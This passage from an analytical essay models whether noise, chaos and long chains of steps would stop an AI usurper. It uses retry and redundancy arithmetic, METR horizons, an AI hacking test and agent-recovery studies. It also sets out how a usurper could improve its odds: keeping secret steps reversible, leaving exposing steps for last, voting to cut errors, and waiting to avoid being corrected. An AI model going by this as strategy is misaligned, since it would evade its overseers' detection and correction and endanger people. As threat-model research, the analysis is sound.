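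OpenAI's 46% is hard to reconcile with a 27-hour horizon. With k at 0.6, an agent with that horizon should complete 83% of three-hour tasks. The same formula gives 46% only if the horizon is about two and a half hours. OpenAI's agents may not have been the ones with the longest horizons in METR's tests, but differences between the tasks probably explain more of the tenfold gap than differences between the agents.

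In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and finds that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those on real work inside Google. Naam converted the projected horizons from scores on a different index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, anyone who applies METR's horizons directly to a takeover is probably overrating the usurper.

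The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from computer security. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a British government test of whether models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The institute had not planted any way in, so a model had to find its own route and follow it to the end. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

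A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, so twelve straight successes do not prove near-certainty. But even 78% is high for a long chain of dependent steps. If a run had 20 steps that the model could neither skip nor repeat, it would need almost a 99% chance of success at each one. More likely, the model made mistakes and recovered from them, which is also one possible reason for a falling hazard. Either way, the length of the chain did little to protect the network.

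### Unclear goals, opponents and mistakes that cannot be undone

METR chose tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can score. METR says that this makes the tasks much cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that agents' results drop substantially when someone judges their work as a whole. In November 2026 METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AIs designed for them useful, and that AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A usurper would face plenty of work like this, such as judging whether an official it has bribed will stay loyal, which no automatic check can determine.

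Nobody in these tests was trying to stop the agent. Ord notes that METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents and only loose limits on resources. Attacking the simulated network was also easier than attacking a real one would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

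Opponents could change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Defenders who notice an intruder search harder, so the hazard might rise as the attempt goes on. If k were 1.5, to take an illustrative value, a usurper would complete a plan twice as long as its horizon 14% of the time, compared with 35% if k were 0.6. Inattentive defenders might not raise k at all.

Mistakes also matter less in the tests than in a real attempt to usurp power. An agent that breaks a program halfway through a task can repair it and still pass, and if it fails completely, METR starts the next run with a fresh copy. A usurper who sends a revealing message to the wrong person can't take it back. METR's success rates therefore include some runs in which the agent fixed a mistake that would have ended a real attempt.

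## Can a usurper who revises the plan escape the arithmetic?

The argument from noise applies the product rule as if the usurper had only one attempt at each step. But real plotters can often try again. They can approach another official if the first refuses a bribe, or wait a day if a storm closes the airfield. This is replanning, or changing the remaining steps in response to what has happened so far.

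A script is a list of actions fixed in advance, while a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. If each of 20 steps can go well or badly, a policy has to cover about a million possible histories (2²⁰), but the usurper only has to work out the next action when the time comes. An AI with internet access can follow a policy, but the AI that starts a disaster with one remark from inside its box needs a script because it never gets to act again.

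### How correction limits drift

If a ship drifts off course by a random amount each hour, as likely to the left as to the right, and nobody corrects its course, the hourly errors add up. After 100 hours, the variance (the average squared error) is 100 times what it was after one hour, so the ship is typically ten times as far off course.

Now suppose a navigator checks the position every hour and removes half the error. Halving an error divides its variance by four, and the next hour adds one new unit of variance. The variance v therefore settles where

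v = v/4 + 1,

which gives v = 4/3. However long the voyage, the variance never exceeds 1.33 times that of a single hour.

Correction depends on fresh information. If the navigator removes half of the error the ship had an hour ago, the variance settles at 2.4. If the information is three hours old, the same rule makes the ship swing more and more widely, because the navigator keeps correcting errors that earlier corrections have already removed. A government can demand hourly reports from its ministries, but a plotter who has to avoid attention may not hear for days that an ally has changed sides. Correction may therefore help defenders more than usurpers.

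Chaos makes correction harder because errors grow by themselves. If each bounce of the pinball multiplies an error by five, a player who removes half the error per bounce still leaves it 2.5 times larger each time. The player has to remove more than 80% to stop the growth, and removing 90% restores the limit of 1.33. The player never needs to forecast beyond the next bounce. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay adds that chaotic systems are also easy to steer, since a tiny push grows just as a tiny error does. But steering requires knowing the system's state precisely enough to choose the right push.

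### Controlling a pendulum without predicting it

The double pendulum that stands upright on a vibrating pivot shows that control doesn't always need even a short forecast. Acheson (1993), in *A pendulum theorem*, worked out when this is possible for a chain of any number of linked pendulums. For two equal weights on light rods of equal length l, the condition is approximately

(1.85/ω) × √(g/l) < ε/l < 0.132.

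Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, ε is how far the pivot moves above and below its middle position, and ω is the frequency of the vibration in radians per second. With 10 cm rods and a pivot that moves 1 cm each way, the pivot has to vibrate at least 29 times a second. The pendulums slowly topple if the pivot moves too little and buckle in growing swings if it moves too far. Between these limits they are surprisingly sturdy. Futility Closet's *Kapitza's Pendulum* (2016) quotes Acheson recalling that pendulums pushed over by about 40 degrees still wobbled back upright, as long as they stayed roughly in line with one another.

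Vibrating the pendulum's pivot makes small errors shrink when they would otherwise grow. *Vibrational Stabilization of the Kapitza Pendulum Using Model Predictive Control* notes that this requires no sensors, because the pivot moves the same way whatever the pendulum does. The pendulum is therefore an example of a script that works. In the paper's simulations, however, control with feedback was significantly more efficient.

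The pendulum example doesn't extend to every unpredictable system. Physicists know the pendulum's equations and control its pivot, but a usurper may find nothing comparable to shake in an army or a stock market. Acheson's result has limits even for pendulums. If the chain's total length stays the same, each extra joint requires a smaller and faster vibration, and no vibration can hold up a perfectly flexible string.

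### Which failures end the plan?

How much replanning helps depends on what happens after a failure. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and let q be the share of failures that are exposing failures, meaning that they reveal the plot or cannot be undone and so end the plan. After any other failure, the usurper can try again with the same chance as before. If s is the chance that the step eventually succeeds, then

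s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s,

because the usurper either succeeds at once or fails harmlessly and is back at the start. Solving for s gives

s = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The product rule still holds when the usurper can revise the plan. A plan of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ, but s is now the chance of getting past each step eventually instead of at the first attempt. The table shows the result for 20 steps.

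| Share of failures that end the plan (q) | 50% per attempt | 90% per attempt | 99% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 80% | 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.03% | 34% | 90% |
| All | 0.0001% | 12% | 82% |

A usurper who succeeds at 90% of attempts has a 12% chance of finishing the plan if every failure exposes them, and an 80% chance if only one failure in ten does. Even a usurper who fails half the time will probably finish if only one failure in a hundred exposes them.

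Multiplying the number of steps by ten has almost the same effect as multiplying q, the share of failures that expose the usurper, by ten. If each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success, a 200-step plan in which one failure in a hundred exposes the usurper succeeds 80% of the time, while a five-step plan in which every failure does so succeeds only 59% of the time. Secrecy and reversibility can therefore matter more than the number of steps, and a critic who counts only steps may badly misjudge a plan. Of the obstacles on Dean Ball's list, human oversight is probably the most important, because it makes failures more likely to expose the usurper.

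The nanofactory scenario looked hopeless if the AI had one attempt at the first crude factory and a 1% chance of success, but the model gives the AI better odds if it can keep trying. If each batch of proteins has a separate 1% chance of working and only one failed batch in a thousand exposes the AI, it gets a working factory 91% of the time, and the process takes about 90 batches on average. If one failed batch in a hundred exposes it, its chance is 50%. The strength of the Understanding AI reviewer's objection to the biology therefore depends on how long the experiments take and who would notice them.

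### When trying again doesn't help

The model assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. This is reasonable when failures come from noise, such as bad weather that may clear by tomorrow, but wrong when they come from a lasting gap in ability, such as the gaps that made GPT-5 fail some of METR's tasks on every attempt. If a usurper has a 90% chance of having the necessary skill and no way to acquire it, its chance of success is still at most 90% after a thousand attempts. Retrying therefore helps most against failures caused by noise, which are the failures that the argument from noise relies on.

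Retrying also takes time, during which something unrelated to the failures may expose the plot. Suppose every attempt carries a 1% risk that a routine audit uncovers it. With q at 1%, a usurper who succeeds at 90% of attempts sees the chance of completing the plan fall from 98% to 78%. For one who succeeds at half, the chance falls further, from 82% to 55%, because that usurper needs about 40 attempts to complete 20 steps, instead of 22.

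Defenders can raise q by keeping better records, requiring a second person's approval or paying more attention after a suspicious event. The usurper can respond by leaving the steps most likely to expose the plot until last. If 18 steps have a q of one in a hundred and the final two allow no second attempt, a usurper who succeeds at 90% of attempts still has a 79% chance overall. Saving those two steps for last doesn't change that figure, but it lets the usurper abandon the plot if the preparations go badly.

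A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects an AI to use this freedom, arguing that it would often do best to wait, even with a plan that would probably work, because a visible failure could get it destroyed or altered. The commenter also doubts that people would recognize an AI's mistakes in time to intervene. The post's author agrees that people won't recognize a superintelligence's errors but worries more that such an AI could kill everyone by accident. If they are right about recognition, q could be low even for an AI that often fails. But people can sometimes stop a plan without recognizing the AI's mistake. For example, a bank that freezes an account after an odd transfer may ruin a plan that nobody at the bank knows about.

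### Byrnes, chess engines and 1a3orn

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Heninger and Johnson with a thought experiment about an AI that only answers questions. If such an AI were on people's side, they would ask it for plans rather than for predictions of unpredictable things, and it would choose plans that didn't depend on such predictions. Another commenter compared this to how people deal with weather, partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes.

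Byrnes's reply works well against any argument that a capable planner would fail because its plan is fragile. It doesn't settle whether every route to a takeover includes an unpredictable step that can't be retried. That depends on the defenders as well as on chaos.

A later LessWrong comment takes the idea further by comparing an AI usurper to a chess engine. Human players tend to keep a couple of lines of attack in mind, the commenter writes, while engines seem to change plans constantly. People also need a simple strategy that they can coordinate around, such as an amphibious invasion of northern France, but an AI might not. (The commenter admits in a footnote to not playing chess.)

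The comparison with chess makes replanning look easier than it would be in a takeover. A chess engine has complete information about the board, and its moves never fail. It can also drop a plan safely, whereas a usurper who drops one halfway may leave behind a bribed official who no longer gains anything by staying quiet.

The commenter also passes on a private reply from the user 1a3orn, who objected that the comparison assumes planning will be especially easy for AI agents. At present, agents built on language models are particularly weak even at medium-term planning and at coping with plans that go wrong. The first AIs able to threaten humanity might therefore be unusually bad at planning relative to their overall ability. This could be true of those early AIs even if a superintelligence replanned without difficulty.

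Someone else answered the chess comparison by linking to *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which a language model played a survival game and searched a partly hidden network of paths. Paglieri and colleagues varied how often the model wrote a new plan, from every step to never, and both extremes did worse than replanning at intermediate intervals. They argue that replanning too often makes an agent backtrack and switch between subgoals before finishing any of them. They then trained a smaller model that learned to replan only when necessary.

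### Do AI agents recover from their own mistakes?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors lead to more errors. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

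The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more often the model made a new mistake at turn 100. Larger models were less affected by the record's length, but errors in it still made them more likely to go wrong. If a usurper behaved the same way, each error would make the next more likely, which is the reverse of the navigator's correction.

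Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring those answers stops errors from spreading without finding or repairing them. A usurper that ignored its record would also forget which officials it had already approached.

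Agents recover from many failures when they get a clear signal that they have failed. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, every agent that ran low on food eventually found some and ate, and every builder whose chosen site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. Weaker agents often succeeded by repeating commands until one worked. Without error messages to prompt them, agents struggled to prepare for later stages and lost track of details. Obvious noise, such as a canceled flight, may therefore be a smaller obstacle for an AI usurper than a misunderstanding that nobody mentions. Repeating an action until it works would also make it harder for the usurper to stay hidden.

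In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents that used ordinary computer programs and identified the mistake that ruined each run. Half of the mistakes took 17 steps or more to become obvious. In one run, an agent asked to place a user's usual restaurant order failed to open the order history at step 3. The mistake became obvious at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

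The researchers then restarted each agent from its own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling it that anything was wrong. A task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, yet the best result at any restart point was 25.5% of tasks, by OpenAI's GPT 5.5. No agent noticed its error more than 44% of the time at any restart point. Noticing the error helped only a little. On average, agents completed the task in 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed it and 12.2% of those in which they did not. They often identified a problem but repaired only part of the damage or none of it.

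A mistake that a usurper never notices can end its plan, just as one that the defenders notice can. If an agent recovered from only a quarter of its failures, q would be 0.75, and a 20-step plan with a 90% chance of success per attempt at each step would succeed 20% of the time. A usurper who never recovers would succeed 12% of the time, which is only slightly worse.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Hu and colleagues counted only mistakes that the agent had not already undone. If an agent immediately corrected nine out of ten mistakes, their test would count only the tenth. They also didn't test the GPT-6 models that broke into the British government's simulated network. Still, the results support 1a3orn's claim that an agent can be quite capable and yet recover poorly from its mistakes. When GPT 5.5 started afresh, it completed 85% of the simpler tasks from which the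 researchers built their longer ones.

More accurate models aren't necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7%. One likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are the hardest for it to detect. The survey concludes that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the software around a model, including how that software catches failures.

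*AgentRewind* (2026) is an example of such software. It lets an agent return to an earlier saved state and try a different course, which raised success rates with several models. In the retry model, this lowers q by making more failures reversible. An AI usurper could use the same method for work on its own computers, but it couldn't regain an official's trust that way.

Training can also improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 8,577 examples of agents finishing a task after an earlier mistake. The model then noticed 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%, and completed 24.5% of tasks from a fresh start, up from 9.2%. Training on a similar amount of successful work raised the completion rate only to 13.8%. Full recovery remained rare, at 4.7% or less on the model's own earlier failures. *ReflectPO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train agents to find and repair their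 own errors, also reports progress but calls independent recovery an open challenge. Developers have strong commercial reasons to solve it, since an office assistant that can't repair its mistakes is of limited use. Defenders who rely on this weakness can expect it to shrink.

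## Do backups and repeated attempts turn noise to the usurper's advantage?

A usurper could prepare several routes to power at once, or fail and start again years later. Either way it needs only one success, so the defenders have to stop every attempt. Their chance of doing so is the product of their chances of stopping each one, and it shrinks as attempts are added, just as a long plan's chance of success shrinks as steps are added.

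If each of m independent routes has a chance p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^m, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Five routes with a 20% chance each therefore give the usurper a 67% chance overall. This is the simplest form of redundancy, which is having several ways to reach the same end.

Where the usurper puts the backups matters as much as how many it has. A 20-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds 12% of the time. Running five complete copies side by side gives a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. Having two independent ways to do each step takes less than half as much work and gives an 82% chance, because each step then fails only 1% of the time. If a complete copy fails at step 19, its 18 earlier successes are wasted, but a backup for step 19 would let the plan continue from there.

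### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann showed in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), that redundancy can make a machine far more reliable than its parts. The basic method is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time.

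The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability ε, and each copy is wrong with probability η, the error after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is below one sixth, voting at every stage keeps the error near a fixed level slightly above ε, no matter how long the chain is. At one sixth or more, the answers gradually become no better than coin tosses.

To make a machine more reliable than its individual parts, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires carrying the same message. In one example, a computer has 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which acts every five microseconds and fails once in 200 operations. With 14,000 copies of every part, the computer would run for about eight hours between errors. A quarter more copies would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

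Language models make such copying easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks. This system instead asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

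If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is first to lead by k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong move gets through about once in a billion, and all million moves are correct about 99.9% of the time. Requiring a four-vote lead would allow a plan a thousand times as long at the same overall reliability. Long chains of steps are therefore much less of an obstacle to an AI that can check each step this way than the product rule suggests.

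The puzzle suits voting unusually well, though, because the researchers gave the model a strategy that determined the correct move at every step. A usurper has no such strategy for deciding which general to approach. The researchers describe their result as a test of executing a plan and leave the harder problem of devising one to later work.

Voting also corrects only the model's own random mistakes. In the puzzle, a disk always goes where the model puts it, so there is no environmental noise. A thousand votes on the best hour to seize an airfield won't prevent a storm at that hour. The usurper would need a second airfield as a backup, which is much harder to get than more votes.

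### Routes that share a weakness

The formula for parallel routes assumes that they fail independently, but nuclear engineers worry a great deal about cases where they don't. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in *Issue 145* that such failures can be a major cause of breakdown in highly redundant systems, where independent failures matter little.

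The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had plenty of backups when an earthquake cut off its outside power in March 2011. The tsunami that followed stopped 11 emergency diesel generators and left one working, according to Tokai University (2025). If each of the 12 had an independent 10% chance of failing in an emergency, at least 11 would fail together about once in nine billion emergencies. The next backup was batteries, but the water flooded some of those too, according to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*.

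The same problem can limit a usurper. Its five routes may look different but still depend on the same data centers, or on the same false belief about how an army will react. In the table, each route has a 20% chance of success, and an assumed share of the failures comes from a single cause that defeats every route.

| Share of a route's failures from the common cause | One route | Two routes | Five routes | Twenty routes |
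|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% | 67% | 99% |
| Half | 20% | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| Nine tenths | 20% | 26% | 28% | 28% |

Each route fails 80% of the time. If half of those failures come from a cause that blocks every route at once, that cause occurs 40% of the time, and the usurper's chance of success can't exceed 60%, however many routes are added.

AI systems may be especially prone to common-cause failure because they make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when the models came from different companies. A usurper that relied on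 several advanced models to check one another would probably get less protection than if the models' errors were independent.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that at a correlation of 0.75, averaging any number of models is worth no more than averaging 1.33 independent ones. Some of this correlation arises because all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and consulting more of them doesn't help. Environmental noise can therefore make all the plans that bet on the same event fail together.

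In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested voting on a more practical task, reading official web pages and listing chemicals' hazards. On chemicals with several hazards, the best of three models made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed 7 times in 69, and the worst failed 30 times in 70. The majority vote failed once in 70. Voting protected against choosing a bad model but did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if the vote-counting software failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

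Extra agents help only if they act on what they see. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Restarting from a saved state would often not have helped either, because in 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

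Secrecy limits redundancy even when the routes are independent, because every extra route gives the defenders another chance to discover the plot. If each route has a probability d of exposing the whole plot before any route succeeds, the usurper's overall chance is

(1 − d)^m × (1 − (1 − p)^m).

With p at 20% and d at 10%, the usurper's chance of success rises from 18% with one route to 40% with five, then falls to 31% with ten and 12% with twenty. If d is 20%, the best number of routes is three, which gives only a 25% chance. If d is 1%, the best number is 14, which gives 83%. Good surveillance therefore removes much of the benefit of backups, even if it rarely catches any particular preparation.

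### Lucky once or lucky always

Staying in power is also a conjunctive plan, because defenders have to survive every year or every attempt. A government with a 2% chance of being overthrown each year has only a 49% chance of lasting 35 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century.

The best-known statement of this point comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where British prime minister Margaret Thatcher was staying for her party's conference. Thatcher survived. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* quotes the IRA's message to her afterwards: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

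The IRA's comparison leaves out the consequences of a failed attempt. Police caught the man who planted the bomb, and he went to prison. McIntyre (2024) argues that the attack united British politicians. According to The Journal, it also set back negotiations between Britain and Ireland, with Thatcher writing that any concessions would look as if the bombers had forced them. The IRA never killed Thatcher, and killing her would not have given it control of Britain, just as the murder of the prime minister Spencer Perceval in 1812 did not bring down the British state. A usurper has to be lucky enough to win power, which is usually much harder than killing whoever holds it.

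Population genetics has a cleaner example of the same arithmetic. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation whose carriers leave 1% more offspring on average still dies out about 98% of the time. At first only one or a few individuals carry it, and they may have no surviving offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. Once there are many carriers, such accidents average out and the advantage makes the mutation spread. A mutation that keeps arising therefore tends to spread eventually. After it has arisen 35 separate times, the chance that it has become established at least once is 51%, the same as the chance that the government above has fallen after 35 years.

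Haldane's result shows how repeated attempts can overcome the protection that noise gives the status quo. Noise destroys most copies of a useful mutation, but each new copy meets different accidents. Similarly, in the first section's example, noise that restores the default outcome cuts a strong usurper's chance of success from 80% to 40%, but three independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 78%. A weak usurper may benefit even more. In a perfectly predictable world, a plan that failed once would fail every time under the same conditions. If noise gives the usurper a 2% chance per attempt, repetition can eventually make success likely.

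How much repetition helps also depends on how varied the defenders are. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used AI to rank applicants. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely, because an applicant whom one firm rejected would tend to do badly at all of them. Banks that all used the same fraud detector would give a usurper fewer independent chances, though a trick that fooled one bank would probably fool them all.

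The "lucky once" argument also depends on the usurper keeping what it wins. If each year usurpers have a 2% chance of taking power and the old government, once ousted, has a 10% chance of regaining it, the usurpers will hold power only a sixth of the time in the long run. An AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to take power back, so the IRA's argument applies fully to that case.

### Warning shots

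A mutation that dies out leaves the rest of the population unchanged, but a failed takeover gives people a reason to prepare. Some skeptics of AI takeover expect early failures to act as warning shots. People would learn which tactics the AI had used, monitor other systems more closely, and spend more on AI safety. These skeptics also expect some AIs to strike before they are ready, because a more powerful rival with different goals might overtake them if they wait.

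The effect on total risk can be large. The table shows what happens if the first attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts never stop.

| Effect of each failure on the next attempt's chance | Second attempt | Third attempt | Total chance that one ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth | 18% | 16% | 88% |
| Falls by half | 10% | 5% | 35% |

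The total chance that a usurper succeeds stays below 100% whenever the chances of the separate attempts add up to a finite number. If the first attempt has a 20% chance and each failure halves the next, the chances add up to 40%, and the total can't exceed that. With slower learning, where the chances fall from 20% to 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on, with the tenth attempt at 2%, their sum grows without limit and a usurper eventually succeeds. The total passes 50% at the 15th attempt but reaches 90% only after about 47,000.

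The usual counter-reply is that if one AI fails to take over, someone will build a more capable one. Suppose that better defenses halve the chance of success after each failure, while progress in AI multiplies it by 1.8 before the next attempt. The chance then falls by only a tenth each time, so the total risk is 88% instead of 35%. If progress doubles the chance each time, it cancels the defenders' gains and a takeover becomes certain in the long run. Defenders therefore have to improve faster than the usurpers do, and keep doing so after every failure. A failed attempt could help here too if it frightened governments into slowing AI development.

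A commenter on the skeptics' argument doubts that early attempts would change much. In the commenter's example, an AI strikes with only a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to stop it soon. If those AIs will have acceptable goals, people were already close to safety and hardly needed the warning. If they won't, the warning is useful only if people act on it extremely quickly. But the later AIs' goals may not be settled yet, and a frightening failure could change how developers train them. Even so, people need time to act on a warning, so the time before the next serious attempt matters as much as the warning itself.

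A long run of failures may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the usurpers that fail first are likely to be weak or impatient, while a patient AI might make its only attempt when its chances are high. Noise gives people some protection against that AI because it can make even good plans fail. If noise cuts a strong usurper's chance of success from 80% to 40%, its first attempt fails 60% of the time instead of 20%. People then get a warning three times as often, as long as they notice the attempt and enough of them survive to respond.

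## Does noise hurt elaborate strategies more than simple ones?

A usurper can choose what kind of plan to follow as well as how many backups to prepare, and noise damages some kinds of plan more than others. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman build on this idea in *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people at many skilled jobs, including hacking and parts of scientific research, but doubt that it will gain much advantage in long-range strategy. They think the world is too unpredictable for the elaborate schemes people imagine a superintelligence carrying out.

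The argument starts from how forecasting errors grow. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow better than a rule of thumb does. Further ahead, everyone's errors grow until they level off at the error of some simple rule, such as quoting the historical average, and beyond that point extra intelligence doesn't improve the forecast.

Suppose that a temperature above or below average keeps 80% of its deviation from one day to the next, with noise added each day. A forecaster who knows this and measures today's temperature perfectly can reduce the average squared error, compared with always guessing the average, by

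0.8^(2t),

where t is the number of days ahead. The reduction is 64% for tomorrow, 11% for five days ahead and 1% for ten. No forecaster can do better, however intelligent.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the finished work on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's or country's strategy is long-term because nobody can judge it with confidence until someone has carried it out. By this definition, even the 27-hour software tasks in METR's tests are short-term.

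They argue that the contest that matters is between people helped by short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have superb engineers, so the second firm's only advantage is its strategy. Its AI chief executive might propose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify, and the board would have to trust it blindly. But people can check an adviser's proposal to sell at a loss to win market share.

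The essay also gives a reason to expect that long-term planners will be hard to train. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 150 will get through 500 actions. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could go back to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return a real government to an earlier state.

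The people in this contest need AI helpers they can trust. A commenter on the essay objected that if training often gives AIs the wrong goals, the AIs guarding humanity might join the usurper. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, added that an AI trained only on short tasks could still acquire long-term goals and pursue them once it could tell that training was over. Barak and Edelman concede that an AI could acquire such goals by accident, but think preventing that would be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals.

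### Swedish doctors and chief executives

The essay uses Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that long-range decisions reward intelligence less. The average score is 5, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
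| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than the chief executives of large firms but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that companies are making a mistake by not hiring cleverer executives, given how much those companies pay the ones they have.

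The data only weakly support a claim about time horizons. AI Impacts points out that the pattern would also appear if executives needed some other quality, such as charisma, and firms had to trade it off against intelligence. A reader commenting under the essay questions the classification, because scientists often follow research programs that take decades, while many companies aim at the next quarter's results and many politicians at the next election.

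The executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. Running a large firm presumably involves longer horizons and more people, so on the essay's argument we would expect scores to fall. Executives of the largest firms also score about the same as lawyers and judges. The table only compares people with other people, so it can't show what happens to a planner far outside the human range.

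### Wealth and technology keep growing

Kosoy's main objection is that the argument from chaos works only for certain quantities. A chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, such as the weather, often settles into a stable probability distribution that doesn't depend on where it started. But resources and technology have no upper bound that matters on the relevant timescale. Economies have grown for centuries without settling into such a distribution, so long-term plans can still succeed.

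A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a usurper's resources grow faster than a rival's by 10% a year on average, while luck moves the gap up or down by about 20% in a typical year. If they start level, the chance that the usurper is ahead after T years is

Φ(0.5 × √T),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the growth rates are continuously compounded. The chance is 69% after one year, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. The usurper's average lead grows in proportion to time, but the effect of luck grows only with its square root, like the errors of the ship that nobody steered. Predicting either side's exact wealth gets harder every year, yet predicting which side will be richer gets easier.

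Barak replied that a simple rule captures such a trend about as well as anything can, and that the rest of the future is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that real processes run on many timescales, from microscopic to cosmic, and that the slow ones respond to the fast ones. A planner could therefore start with the slow processes and work back to what has to happen soon.

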